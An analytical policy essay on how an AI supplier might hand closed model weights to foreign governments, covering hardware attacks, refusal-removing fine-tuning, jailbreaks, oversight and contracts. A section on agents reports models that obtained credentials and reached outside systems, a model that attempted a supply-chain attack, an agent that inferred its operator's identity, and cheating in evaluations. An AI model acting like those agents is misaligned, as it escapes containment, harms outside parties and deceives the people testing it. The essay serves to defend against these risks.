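In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three attacks that rely on physical access to a server. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, defeated SGX and SEV-SNP, Intel's and AMD's systems for protecting data in a server's memory. WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, also defeated SGX. TEE.fail, by a partly overlapping team, extended the results to newer servers and to TDX, the Intel system that many confidential GPU servers depend on. Each attack used equipment costing about $1,000 or less.

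TEE.fail matters most for model weights because it showed that secrets taken from the main processor could make an unprotected machine pass the attestation checks for NVIDIA's confidential computing. This did not require breaking into the GPUs. All the signatures would be valid, so a supplier relying on those checks could send its key to a machine that exposed the weights to the machine's owner.

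Intel and AMD replied that they do not claim that their products prevent such attacks, and AMD said it planned no fix. NVIDIA said it was aware of the research and that physical security at the site reduces the risk. These answers are reasonable for a bank that rents servers from a large cloud company, but they do not help a supplier whose customer controls the physical security.

Confidential computing still stops a hacker in another country, or an administrator who can log in but cannot get into the machine room, because all three attacks required someone to handle the server. If the recipient's guards are honest and competent, they make up for the weakness to physical attack. A supplier that distrusts the recipient needs another way to protect the server from physical attack.

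### Enclosures and people

One option, from Nevo and colleagues, is to hold the weights on dedicated hardware inside a box that reacts to being opened. Such hardware is still only a proposal. They base the design on the hardware security module, a hardened unit that banks and internet certificate authorities use to hold their most valuable keys. They consider the design far more robust than their other proposals and would use it for every on-premises deployment at SL5.

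Size is one obstacle to making a server tamper-resistant. A security module can be a single card that wipes its keys when someone drills into it. A server with eight modern GPUs gives off more than 10 kilowatts of heat, so its enclosure has to let in a lot of air or liquid while keeping out tools. It must also not destroy the key whenever a technician changes a fan. Nevo and colleagues ask for "Security Level 6" of the American standard FIPS 140-3, but the standard has only four levels, so a specification can't use that requirement as written. They also warn that meeting the standard may not be enough and suggest asking national security agencies for guidance.

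Tamper-evident seals are cheaper, but they only show that somebody has opened the box. Roger Johnston's team at Los Alamos examined more than 200 kinds of seal and found ways to defeat all of them, usually within minutes and with simple tools. Seals work better when inspectors are trained to recognize signs of tampering. But inspectors can only find tampering when they visit, so with two visits a year a host could have months to extract the weights before anyone looked.

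The supplier can instead keep its own people at the site. Nevo and colleagues would bar anyone from interacting with an SL5 system alone, and the two sides could apply this rule by pairing one person from the recipient with one from the supplier. When Britain hosted American Thor missiles between 1958 and 1963, a launch similarly needed a British officer and an American officer, each with a key. Permanent staff would make it very difficult for one dishonest technician to attack the system secretly. They could also restart the machine and carry out inspections without waiting for a courier.

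Two engineers on site could not stop the host government from taking control of the room. The police can remove them in an afternoon, or a ministry can decline to renew their visas. But the engineers can warn the supplier, which would get no warning from a remote air-gapped machine. If they can erase the keys before they leave, they may also deny the host a working copy. A partner that wants the model so that it can keep using it during a dispute with Washington is unlikely to agree to that.

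### Marks that identify a leaked copy

If the weights leak, the supplier will want to know whose copy it was. It can give each recipient a slightly different version, marked by a hidden pattern in the weights or an unusual answer to a secret question. Checking for the pattern requires the leaked file, but the secret question can also identify a copy that somebody runs as an online service.

In January 2024, a model called Miqu appeared online. It came from Mistral, a French developer that licenses models to run on customers' machines. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. He described the leaked copy as watermarked, but Mistral did not say whether it used the watermark to find the source, so the case is weak evidence that watermarks work. It is better evidence that an ordinary employee of a friendly customer can leak a model that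 the developer cannot get back.

Marks do badly against people who try to remove them. Lukas and colleagues tested schemes for marking image-recognition models in 2022 and found none that was robust in practice. Developers of marking schemes for language models have often reported that their marks survive ordinary fine-tuning. But in 2025, Nasery and colleagues took the role of a hostile model holder and bypassed ten recent schemes while keeping the models useful. Two recipients could also compare their copies to see where the weights differed.

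Even if a mark survives, it would not settle who is to blame. It can show that the leaked file began as the copy sent to one ministry, but someone may have stolen the file from the ministry, or the ministry may accuse the supplier, which also knows the mark. A mark is also useful only if the supplier can see the leaked model or its answers, and an intelligence service that runs a stolen copy on its own closed network will give it no opportunity. Marks are worth adding because they take little effort to add and may deter a contractor who is thinking of selling the file, but nobody should approve a transfer because of them.

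### What survives a determined host state

| Protection | Foreign thief or hacker | One dishonest employee | Host state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guards, screening and two-person rules | Strong | Good | None, because the state gives the orders |
| Limit on outgoing data | Good, if someone watches the traffic | Weak against a drive in a pocket | None |
| Encrypted file without its key | Strong | Strong | Strong until the supplier releases the key |
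| Confidential computing and attestation | Good from a distance | Good, unless the employee can work on the server unobserved | Delay |
| Tamper-reacting enclosure | Good | Good | Longer delay, though nobody has tested one at this scale |
| Supplier staff on site | Good | Good | Warning |
| Identifying marks | Little | Some deterrence | None if the state uses the copy secretly |

These ratings are judgements, and the last column assumes a state that is willing to break its agreement and has the machine, laboratories and time. Against such a host, the only protection that holds is a key the supplier has not yet released. Once the machine has decrypted the weights, an expiry date protects them only while the hardware enforcing it remains secure.

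The supplier can still put a value on delay. If breaking the seal takes S months, that time comes off the lead calculated earlier, the gap to published models (G) minus the model's age at delivery (A):

G − A − S months

If downloadable models trail the best models by seven months, the host receives a model that is three months old, and the seal on its weights lasts two months, then breaking the seal would give the host a readable copy with a two-month lead over anything it could download. In exchange, it would lose the supplier's trust and access to every later version. Few allies would find that attractive. This calculation is not reassuring if the model has a capability that no published model has.

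A sealed machine suits a partner whose government the supplier trusts but whose staff, contractors and network it cannot fully vet. It doesn't make an untrustworthy government a safe recipient, so the supplier should send such a government only a model it could accept being copied, or send no weights at all.

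## Keeping safeguards working after the handover

A sealed machine can stop the recipient's staff from copying a model, but they can still ask the model for help with forbidden work. Its trained refusals are part of the weights, but somebody at the new site has to take over the filters, account checks, monitoring and bans that a supplier runs when it hosts a model itself.

### Which safeguards travel

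Anthropic's protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 show how much work it takes to maintain safeguards. Separate language models called classifiers check prompts and answers in real time and block a narrow range of harmful information, at first only about biological weapons. Slower monitors check conversations afterwards. Anthropic pays outsiders to report jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past the safeguards, and has security firms search black markets for others. When it learns of a jailbreak, it aims to strengthen the classifiers within days to weeks. Anthropic can exempt vetted customers from some of the blocking, and can end an exemption if it sees misuse.

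Anthropic uses the same classifiers when Claude runs on other companies' clouds, so classifiers can work on machines the developer doesn't own. But a cyber agency whose daily work triggers them has a much stronger reason to switch them off than a cloud company does.

| Safeguard | Does it travel? | Who runs it at a sealed site? | Who runs it under full custody? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Yes, inside the weights | Nobody needs to; they stay as delivered | Recipient, which can train them away |
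| Input and output filters | Only if the supplier includes them | The locked software | Recipient, if it chooses to |
| Account checks | No | Recipient | Recipient |
| Usage monitoring | The software can, the supplier's analysts usually can't | Recipient | Recipient, if it keeps logs |
| Bans | No | Recipient | Recipient |

With a managed system, the supplier can still run most of these safeguards over the network.

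*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls outside filters "trivial" to disable for anyone who has the model. The paper is about published weights, but the same applies to a private copy, because the filter is a separate program that the holder can choose not to run. Supplying the filter also creates a risk, because people at the site could repeatedly test prompts against it without risking a ban, then use the ones that get through on the supplier's hosted service.

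### What fine-tuning does to refusals

Developers usually add refusals late in training, and a little more training can undo them. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models and scored each result from 0 to 1 by how fully and convincingly the model answered harmful requests. It counted only attacks that reduced the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth, since a model that complies but has become much less capable is little use to anyone. For every model, at least one of these attacks produced a score above 0.74.

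These models had at most 8 billion weights, far fewer than a frontier model. Early tests on two larger models suggest that size does not help preserve safeguards. With only 64 training examples, Hossain and colleagues brought a Llama model with 70 billion weights to 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion version. However, CTC at West Point's *Guardrails Under Test* warns that removing refusals at frontier scale is uncertain and can degrade the model.

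Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakens refusals. The smaller Llama model still averaged 0.35 after such training. A ministry that trains a model on its own paperwork could therefore lose some of the safeguards without meaning to or noticing, so it needs to retest refusals after every round of training.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) considered a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not train such a model from scratch. Many states that might receive closed weights roughly fit that description.

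The researchers nearly eliminated the model's refusals of unsafe requests without lowering its score on a test of expert science questions. They then trained it for biology and hacking. The biology training helped, partly because the model had stopped refusing and partly because it got better at searching the web. The model still beat OpenAI's closed o3 model on only one of the four in-house biology tests, by one point. The hacking training made almost no difference. The original model had never refused the hacking tasks, and it mostly failed them by managing time poorly, using tools clumsily and stopping too early.

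OpenAI's safety group concluded that the altered model did not reach the High threshold in either field, according to the company's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Wallace and colleagues admit that their training data were limited and that most of their tests were harmless stand-ins for dangerous work.

The reassuring result applies only to gpt-oss-120b. Removing a model's refusals exposes whatever harmful ability it already has, and gpt-oss-120b had little. A supplier of a 2026 frontier model can't assume the same result, but it can run the same test by removing its own model's refusals and measuring what the model then does. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release.

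### Models built to resist retraining

Researchers trying to build models whose safeguards survive hostile training often report that their methods withstand thousands of training steps, but Casper and colleagues find that the best methods last only several hundred when others attack them. Hossain and colleagues tested seven such defences, and none withstood a full-strength attack. A published model protected by one of the seven, TAR, did somewhat better than the rest, but its score on the knowledge test had fallen from about 45 per cent to 18 before anyone attacked it.

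Some defences did work against a much weaker attack, in which only 2 per cent of the training data was harmful. One defence, tuned against that attack, cut a model's score from 0.56 to 0.07. This could protect a ministry that accidentally includes a few harmful examples in its training data, but it would not stop one that wanted to remove the refusals.

Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the original training has worked better. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes models trained on data without text about dual-use biology. They were as good as ordinary models at other subjects, and they resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on 300 million tokens. But 300 million tokens is not much for a state. By the usual rule of six operations per token for each weight in use, training a model like Kimi K3 on that much text would take:

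6 × 104 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.9 × 10^20 operations

A GPU that sustains 10^15 operations per second would need about 52 hours, and 16 of them would need a little over three hours. A real run would be less efficient, and a bigger model might need more or less text. Casper and colleagues estimate that attacks of thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. They are unsure whether collecting the right training data would be a serious obstacle.

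Missing knowledge can also come back without any training. The filtered models could answer questions about biological threats when the prompt included a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer. Filtering seems to work for whole fields of science but not for general habits such as refusing harmful requests. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* summarises an October 2026 study of open-weight protein-design models, in which filtering was effective but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

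Filtering still makes casual misuse harder, but none of these methods justifies giving full custody to a recipient the supplier wouldn't trust with an unrestricted model.

### What a sealed system changes

A sealed machine that permits only inference has no command for changing the weights, so the recipient cannot train the refusals away while the seal is intact. The supplier can also include the filters in the software that attestation covers, so that a machine without them never gets the decryption key, though this too works only while the seal is intact.

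Casper and colleagues doubt that locking a model to particular hardware is practical for open-weight models, because it needs specialised equipment and could help only in niche cases. A transfer to one ministry is such a case, because the supplier knows where every machine is and can choose the equipment.

The recipient's users can still try jailbreaks, and may succeed just by repeating a request. When DeepSeek V4 Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, AISI got past the refusals by asking again a few times. In February 2026 it also introduced an automated technique that produces jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. On a hosted service, the provider would notice thousands of failed attempts from one account, but at a sealed site they would go unnoticed unless the recipient was looking for them. The locked software should therefore slow down or suspend any account that keeps setting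 off the filter, and record that it did so.

If the machine can fine-tune the model, the supplier can have the machine run a fixed set of safety tests after each fine-tuning job and discard any version that fails. The partner would want to know how often the tests reject safe versions. It may also object, correctly, that the supplier is deciding what the partner's model can become.

### What the supplier loses

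The first safeguard the supplier loses is its ability to monitor for misuse. The site's own staff can only partly replace this monitoring, because they see only their own users and cannot compare them with other customers' accounts.

Repairs also become slower. Suppose the supplier needs 7 days to fix a weakness, the site accepts deliveries every 30 days, and its staff test each one for 7 days before installing it. The weakness may then stay open for up to:

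7 + 30 + 7 = 44 days

Hosted customers would be exposed for only the first seven. An emergency delivery could shorten the wait if the parties had already agreed on how to make one.

Finally, the supplier can no longer withdraw a faulty model on its own. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, which by early 2026 had more than 3 million downloads a month. A private transfer is easier to reverse than a public release, because the supplier knows who has the model and can contact them. Still, the recipient has to agree to act. Anthropic, for example, had no way of altering Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks.

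### Four ways to keep some oversight

No public contract shows how a supplier and a foreign government have solved these problems at a sealed site. The four obvious options would each require the recipient to give up some secrecy.

**Signed updates.** The supplier can digitally sign each update, staff can carry it in on a drive, and the machine can refuse any file whose signature doesn't match. A signature proves who made the file and that nobody changed it on the way, but it doesn't prove the contents are harmless. The recipient will object that it cannot inspect encrypted weights, and that any drive going into a classified network could bring in hostile code or take secrets out. The recipient can reduce these risks by testing the update on a separate machine and destroying the drive afterwards. Filter updates are much smaller and more urgent than new model versions, so they should travel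 separately.

Updates also create a conflict over old versions. The partner wants to keep the previous model in case the new one behaves worse, while the supplier wants the old one erased because it has a known weakness. A sensible compromise is to let the partner switch back for a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, after which the machine erases the old version.

**Summaries of local logs.** The full logs can stay on site while the supplier receives only totals, such as the number of active accounts, requests, blocked answers and suspended users. Even totals can reveal secrets. A sudden rise in night-time use may give away an operation, and a count of blocked questions about chemical weapons suggests what an agency is investigating. Reporting every three months in broad ranges hides most of this but makes the summaries less useful. The supplier also can't tell from totals whether activity is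 an authorised hacking exercise or an attack. Totals are most useful for showing that a filter has stopped working or that far more people are using the model than the licence allows.

A **joint review board** of a few cleared people from each side could meet at the site and read a sample of flagged conversations. Only this option lets the supplier's representatives judge what users were doing. It is also the hardest for an intelligence service to accept, because foreigners employed by a private company would be reading its questions. The Pentagon objected strongly to what it saw as a demand by Anthropic for a say in operations. A board is more likely to be accepted if it reviews cases afterwards and has no power over operations. The recipient could withhold particular cases as long as it told the board how many.

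**A national institute as monitor.** The recipient's own AI safety institute could inspect the logs and tell the supplier only whether the safeguards were working. Its staff, as citizens of the recipient state, could get security clearance. Institutes already have some experience of working together across borders. Britain's signed an agreement with its Australian counterpart in May 2026, and Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on AI security in June. An intelligence service may still not want another department to see its work. The supplier's concern is that the institute answers to the government it is supposed to watch. The institute could catch a rogue official or a ministry exceeding its authority, but it would probably not report misuse that its own prime minister had approved.

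For a tax office, signed updates and log summaries should be enough. A cyber agency with a more dangerous model should also accept review by an institute. If the agency refuses every form of outside review, the supplier should assume that the model will do anything the agency asks, and decide on that basis whether to hand over the weights.

### When the model itself reaches outside

The danger can come from the model itself as well as from people. Frontier models also work as agents that run programs, log in to systems and carry out long tasks with little supervision. In 2026 several agents reached external systems without authorisation.

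In July, OpenAI was testing several of its most capable models with reduced safeguards in an environment it believed was isolated. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the models obtained credentials, found a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, which distributes open-weight models. Meta reported in August that its AI had hacked another company. Agents also took sustained action against real people and organisations during a routine hacking evaluation at UK AISI, the British government's AI testing institute. The institute later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people install.

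Woodward and Rogoyski reject the claim, made by much of the press, that OpenAI's models had gone rogue, because it shifts the blame from the people who had switched off safeguards and failed to isolate the test. They say the models did as they were told, and nobody had reliably enforced any limits. They are right about who was responsible, but the models' behaviour matters too. UK AISI described its own case as involving "alignment failures". In simulations, it also found that GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models, so a recipient shouldn't expect the next version to be easier to contain.

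Woodward and Rogoyski also argue that any organisation can practise containment on its own infrastructure without owning a frontier model. This is encouraging for ministries, but OpenAI and AISI have far more experience than most of them and still failed at containment. An air gap would have blocked the route to Hugging Face, but OpenAI had believed that its environment was isolated. An agent could also damage systems inside a classified network.

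A less experienced recipient should begin with a model that only answers questions and has no tools. When the recipient does allow agents, each one should run on a temporary machine that can reach only the systems needed for its task. Network equipment has to enforce that limit because written instructions can't block a connection. Clear instructions are still useful, and Moonshot advises users to give Kimi K3 explicit boundaries because it may make unexpected decisions when its instructions are ambiguous.

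OpenAI's models obtained credentials, so passwords and access keys should not be left on machines that an agent can search. The agent should have its own account, which expires when the task ends. Its logs should go to a computer that it cannot alter, and someone on duty must have the authority to stop the agent without asking a minister.

An agent can also learn more from its surroundings than its operators expect. In April 2026 UK AISI described putting an open-source agent in a sandbox, a closed-off environment for running untrusted programs. Despite precautions, the agent worked out which organisation it was in, inferred the identity of an operator and reconstructed part of the institute's research history. An intelligence service would have to remove the clues that make this possible, or assume that they could appear in anything the agent wrote.

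The recipient can get help with much of this work. AISI has built a test of whether agents can break out of a common type of sandbox, and its engineers have used frontier models to look for configuration mistakes on their own platform. The supplier can also switch tools on in stages, as the site's staff show they can control them.

### Acceptance tests

The supplier and the recipient should agree on the tests and on what counts as failure before either sees any results. Running the same tests before delivery and after installation shows whether anything changed in between.

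| What to test | Before delivery, at the supplier | After installation, at the site |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | Partner's sample tasks | The same tasks, with similar results |
| Refusals and filters | Agreed lists of forbidden and permitted requests | The same lists, and again after every update or fine-tuning job |
| Jailbreaks | Independent testers attack the model for a fixed number of days | A shorter repeat, including attacks discovered since |
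| Ability without refusals | Supplier removes them from a test copy and measures hacking, biology and chemistry separately | No repeat, because the site should not hold such a copy |
| Logs | Check that the software records blocked requests | Staff send marked test requests and look for them in the logs and the summary |
| Containment | Agents get tasks that tempt them to leave a sandbox | Decoy passwords and servers show whether an agent strays |
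| Stopping and going back | Rehearse both on a test machine | An unannounced drill, with a time limit |

The lists of requests have to be long enough. If a model answers none of n forbidden requests, testers can be about 95 per cent confident that its failure rate on similar requests is below 3 ÷ n. With 300 requests, this gives:

3 ÷ 300 = 1 per cent

To show a rate below 0.1 per cent, they would need 3,000. The calculation doesn't cover a user who keeps searching for the one prompt that works, so the jailbreak tests are separate. The list also needs many permitted requests, because a filter that blocks everything would get a perfect score on the forbidden ones.

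Testers should review the record of what the model did as well as its scores. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. An agent may look more skilled than it is if it found the answer in a file left on the test machine, and safer than it is if it noticed that the test contained decoys.

The recipient can run most of the site's first round of tests without the closed model. It can install an open-weight model such as Kimi K3, give it the same tools and accounts, and use it to test logging, containment and stopping. If the agent escapes or the logs miss the marked requests, staff can fix the site while the supplier still holds the key to the closed model's weights.

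## What the agreement must say, and how the arrangement ends

Once a recipient holds a readable copy of the weights, no court can verifiably get it back. The agreement should therefore rely on remedies that the supplier can use without the recipient's help, such as withholding the next version, no longer renewing a sealed machine's permission to run, or keeping a deposit that the recipient paid at the start. Suing is a poor substitute because, even if a foreign state waives its immunity and accepts arbitration, a supplier that wins must still find state property that a court will let it seize.

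The parties need two documents. A contract between the supplier and the recipient covers price, support and use. An agreement between their governments covers things a company cannot promise or demand, such as visas for inspectors. GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025) describes a similar arrangement for American arms, in which foreign governments accept conditions on what the arms may be used for, whether they may be passed on and how they must be secured. These conditions appear either in the papers for a particular sale or in a standing bilateral agreement. No comparable agreement for closed frontier weights is public, so the terms here are proposals.

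### The clauses

| Clause | Can anyone check compliance? | Remedy once the recipient has a readable copy |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted users and uses | Partly, if an outsider can sample the recipient's logs | Withhold updates and support |
| Sites | Yes for machines, no for copies | Demand that a machine go back; a copied file is out of reach |
| Fine-tuning and derived models | Only if the recipient submits them for testing | Refuse to support the changed version |
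| Onward transfer | Only if the copy surfaces | Claim damages; ask governments to act against the new holder |
| Security standard | Yes, through outside testers | Hold back the next version until the site is repaired |
| Inspection | Yes, because a refusal is obvious | Treat refusal as a breach |
| Incident reporting | Only if the incident comes to light another way | Keep part of the deposit |
| Updates | Yes on the machines that inspectors see | Stop supporting the old version |
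| Liability | Yes, because payment is visible | Keep the deposit, then go to arbitration |
| Breach | Depends on which clause the recipient broke | End the licence, though the model still runs |
| Expiry | The date is certain, but a disconnected site can go on using the model unseen | None that stops the model |
| Destruction or return | Yes for the drives delivered, no for copies | None that recovers the file |

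A sealed machine improves most of the right-hand column, because the supplier can let its permission run out.

A vague clause on permitted users and uses can fail even when someone notices a problem. In one case GAO examined, a partner may have used an American aircraft for unauthorised purposes. The State Department decided there was no violation because the sale agreement had not clearly defined the limits. A contract for weights should name the units that may have accounts and list forbidden uses as specific tasks, such as choosing targets or searching citizens' messages.

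A defence ministry may want an exception for emergencies. Britain got one in 1962, when it agreed to use its American Polaris missiles for the defence of the Western alliance except where it decided that "supreme national interests are at stake", according to the U.S. Navy's *Polaris Sales Agreement*. Such an exception lets the recipient decide when it applies. But if the ministry already holds a readable copy of the weights, the supplier gives up little by granting the exception, and in return it can ask the ministry to report afterwards on any use of it.

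**Sites.** The contract should list each room and the serial number of each machine that holds the weights, and require written consent before a machine is moved. The State Department has confirmed that one partner moved American fighter jets to bases Washington had not approved and flew them from there. In wartime the ministry may have to move the machines first and give notice within a day.

The contract has to cover models derived from the original as well as the original itself. The parties can borrow wording from BIS's rescinded rule, which covered weights that someone "further trained or modified" by fine-tuning, compression or other techniques. That wording probably doesn't cover a new model trained on the original's answers, so the parties should add that case. The ministry should keep ownership of its training data, and the supplier should not receive a copy of a model trained on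 secrets.

**Onward transfer.** BIS drafted a one-page certificate for chips in which a named official of the buyer promised not to pass the chips to companies based outside a list of allied countries without permission. A ministry could sign something similar for weights, but the promise should also cover transfers to other agencies of its own government. GAO describes a partner that moved American military vehicles between its own units in January 2023. The State Department decided within two months that the move was not a violation but needed correcting, and was still working on the correction in April 2025.

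The security clause should specify the standard to be met, who will test against it, and how much time is allowed for repairs. The inspection clause should specify who may enter, how many hours' notice they must give, and which cabinets they may open.

Reporting needs deadlines, because both sides have reasons to stay quiet. The Pentagon's arms-sales agency had 158 possible violations on its list in February 2025. Partners had reported problems in 15 cases, and officials learned of 12 from the news or social media. One defence official told GAO that staff might not report badly stored night-vision devices for fear of upsetting relations with the partner. The State Department heard of one incident more than a year late. A contract could require notice of suspected copying within 24 hours and penalise concealment more heavily than the lapse itself.

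**Updates.** The recipient will want new versions, but the supplier can promise them only as far as US law allows. Chavez notes that several companies advising Commerce on its AI export programme warned that Washington might disrupt or withdraw a service after the sale. The contract can at least end the recipient's payments for updates if Washington blocks them. It can also require the supplier to place the serving code and renewal tools with a third party in case the supplier goes bankrupt, as business software contracts often do.

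**Liability.** A leak could cause more damage than a ministry would agree to pay for, and most of the victims would not be parties to the agreement. The two sides will probably settle on a cap on liability and a deposit. The deposit could shrink as each version of the model ages and a leak would do less public harm.

**Breach.** Threatening to withhold future deliveries works only if the supplier is willing to do it. In 12 incidents that GAO selected for study, it found that US officials had approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to the partners involved while the incidents were under investigation. A supplier with a large contract at stake would be similarly tempted to keep delivering. Deliveries of new versions should therefore stop automatically when a serious incident has stayed unresolved for, say, 30 days, unless both governments agree in writing to continue.

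**Expiry and destruction.** The ministry can rarely return the drives, because military security rules usually stop used drives from leaving a classified site. It can instead destroy them on site while the supplier's staff check off the serial numbers. For a sealed machine, erasing the decryption key matters more than shredding the drives, because it also makes any encrypted backup useless. Erasing a key does not disable a readable copy, and the supplier gets only a certificate, signed by an official, that it was destroyed.

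### Four precedents

Governments have long given allies things they did not want passed on. To guard against that, they have counted the objects, controlled the supply of parts or fuel, and relied on trust. Model weights are a file, which cannot be counted like an object and needs no spare parts, so each precedent applies only partly.

The State Department's Blue Lantern programme checks the buyers of commercially exported American arms. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements* reports that the programme began more than 390 checks in 82 countries in fiscal year 2025. Of the more than 350 cases it closed, 27 per cent were unfavourable, down from over a third in the law firm's summary for 2024. The most common cause, in 55 cases, was a refusal to cooperate. Officials use a watch list to help pick cases, so 27 per cent overstates the problem among exports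 in general.

The Pentagon's Golden Sentry programme covers arms that the government itself transfers. For the most sensitive items, officials check serial numbers and storage every year, and some also look for broken seals on missile containers. This monitoring relies on inventories, and it has failed in wartime. *Pentagon watchdog raps delinquent tracking of over $1B in high-tech weapons* (Breaking Defense, 2024) reports that in June 2023 inventories were overdue for 59 per cent, by value, of the closely monitored items in Ukraine. Noury's *Over $13 billion in US military aid to Israel improperly tracked* (2025) reports that the Pentagon had records for 69 per cent of such items in Israel before the Gaza war and 44 per cent in November 2024.

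Golden Sentry also does little to detect misuse. GAO's *Northern Triangle* (2022) reports that, according to Pentagon officials, the program was designed to verify custody and physical security, not how recipients use equipment. In one case, the Pentagon determined that Guatemala had used American Jeeps to intimidate US embassy officials, and the Jeeps were still in Guatemala's custody at the time. A ministry could likewise pass every inspection while using the model for forbidden work.

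The supplier can also use the yearly count for sealed machines, since they are physical objects with serial numbers. This is a good argument for sealing, but a yearly visit is too infrequent for a model whose lead may last only months.

Britain's nuclear deterrent uses American Trident missiles, carried on British submarines and fitted with British warheads. Chatham House's *The UK's nuclear deterrent relies on US support* (2025) explains that the prime minister can launch the missiles without outside input, but that they return to the United States for maintenance every few years. Chatham House says Britain bought the missiles, while SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, wrote in 2015 that Britain leases them from a pool of 58 shared with the US Navy.

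If American support for Trident ended tomorrow, Britain's stockpiles and trained staff would keep the system going for several years and perhaps a decade, according to UK Defence Journal's *What is Operational Independence, and Why is Trident Considered Operationally Independent*. Britain's dependence on that support still gives Washington leverage. Chatham House warns that the United States could threaten to ignore the agreement, and Dombey's *Britain's Nuclear Subservience* quotes the Liberal Democrat leader Ed Davey's complaint that Britain must build its own missiles or accept "whatever terms the president gives us".

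Weights need no maintenance, so the closest a supplier can come to withholding spare parts is withholding new versions. A model may lose its advantage within a year, so this would hurt a cyber agency sooner than withholding maintenance would hurt the Royal Navy, whose missiles still deter when they are old. It would matter little to a ministry that is content with the copy it has. Chips do wear out, but a ministry that needs only one or two servers can buy spares in advance.

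**Australia's submarine reactors.** Under the AUKUS partnership, Australia plans to receive American nuclear-powered submarines from the early 2030s and later build its own to a shared design. The United States and Britain will supply the reactors as complete welded units that need no refuelling during the submarine's life. Australia has promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, and in 2024 it agreed to indemnify both suppliers against nuclear risks.

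These reactors look like the closest match to a sealed server, and the indemnity is a useful model for the liability clause. But a reactor's seal is much stronger than a server's, because opening a reactor is dangerous and hard to hide, and the fuel cannot go into a weapon without chemical processing for which Australia has no plant. Somebody who gets the weights out of a sealed server can run them on ordinary GPUs the same day. The suppliers also cannot use refuelling as leverage, so they rely on counting a few very large objects and on trusting Australia. No reactor has been transferred yet, so nobody knows how well the terms work.

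**Nuclear cooperation agreements.** Before American companies can export reactors or fuel, the United States needs a 123 agreement, named after a section of the Atomic Energy Act, with the other country. The partner normally needs American consent before it transfers the material to a third country, enriches it or reprocesses it. These consent rights also cover plutonium made in an American-supplied reactor, much as a contract for weights should cover fine-tuned versions. If the partner tests a nuclear device, the United States can demand the material and equipment back.

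The wording of nuclear agreements works well for model weights, but the verification doesn't, because it relies on weighing and measuring the material. A consent right over a weights file therefore depends almost entirely on the partner's honesty. Belfield borrows from nuclear institutions because training a frontier model takes huge, visible and scarce hardware, and many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. That is a good reason to compare chips with nuclear goods, but it doesn't apply to finished weights.

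### A hypothetical case

Suppose the defence ministry of an allied country asks an American supplier to let it run the supplier's current model at two air-gapped sites for three years. The ministry wants to use the model to analyse classified reports and find flaws in its own software.

1. **Export law.** Under the rules of December 2026, the weights probably need no licence, and in this country neither do the servers. The supplier has no letter from Commerce about the model and tells officials of its plan.
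2. **Need.** Neither site can connect to a hosted service. On a sample of the ministry's own tasks, the best open-weight model missed too many flaws.
3. **The supplier's role.** The ministry does not need to inspect or retrain the weights in secret, so a sealed system is enough. Each permission lasts 120 days and the supplier renews it every 30, which guarantees the ministry at least 90 days after a cut-off.
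4. **The model.** Tests show that the current model is more reliable than the best published one but has no dangerous capability that the published one lacks. The supplier holds every version back for three months before sending it to any site it does not run.
5. **The recipient.** The ministry has a good record with controlled technology, but an outside contractor with unclear ownership maintains one site. The ministry agrees to use its own staff instead.
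6. **Security.** Independent testers must find that both sites meet RAND's SL4. Whoever brings the monthly renewal code also checks the seals.
7. **Safeguards.** The filters are part of the locked software, and the model has no tools in the first year. The country's own AI security institute reads a sample of the logs.

The second site deserves another look. At the illustrative risk of 2 per cent per site per year, two sites over three years have about an 11 per cent chance of losing a copy. If the second site is only a reserve, it can hold the encrypted file without the key until the main site fails. That removes most of its risk, and the total falls to roughly:

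1 − 0.98^3 ≈ 6 per cent

The ministry could not start the reserve until a courier brought the key, and the supplier could refuse to send it during a dispute. A ministry that cannot accept this has to justify the extra risk of a second working copy.

The parties also have to decide how often to send a new version. With the seven-month gap used earlier, a version that is three months old on delivery stays ahead of free models for four months. Sending a new version every four months would keep the ministry slightly ahead. That would take nine deliveries in three years, any of which Washington could block, and the site would always be worth attacking. A ministry that mainly summarises reports could take one version a year and accept that free models will overtake each version before the next arrives.

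The ministry chooses four months, and the parties agree on these terms:

- **Users and uses:** 400 named accounts in two directorates. The contract forbids targeting, attacks on other countries' networks and surveillance of citizens.
- **Sites:** two listed rooms, the second as a reserve without a key.
- **Changes and transfers:** no fine-tuning in the first year, and no transfer to anyone, including other ministries.
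- **Security and inspection:** a full test of both sites every year, monthly checks of the seals, and one unannounced visit a year.
- **Incidents:** notice within 24 hours of suspected copying.
- **Updates:** a new version every four months if it passes the same danger tests and Washington does not object. Urgent filter repairs travel separately.
- **Liability and breach:** a deposit that shrinks as each version ages, and an automatic stop to new versions after 30 days without a resolution.
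- **Expiry:** the last version arrives in month 32. In month 36 the machines erase their keys and the ministry destroys the drives in front of the supplier's staff.

Different facts would change the answer:

| If instead ... | The answer becomes |
|---|---|
| Commerce requires a licence and refuses it | Refusal |
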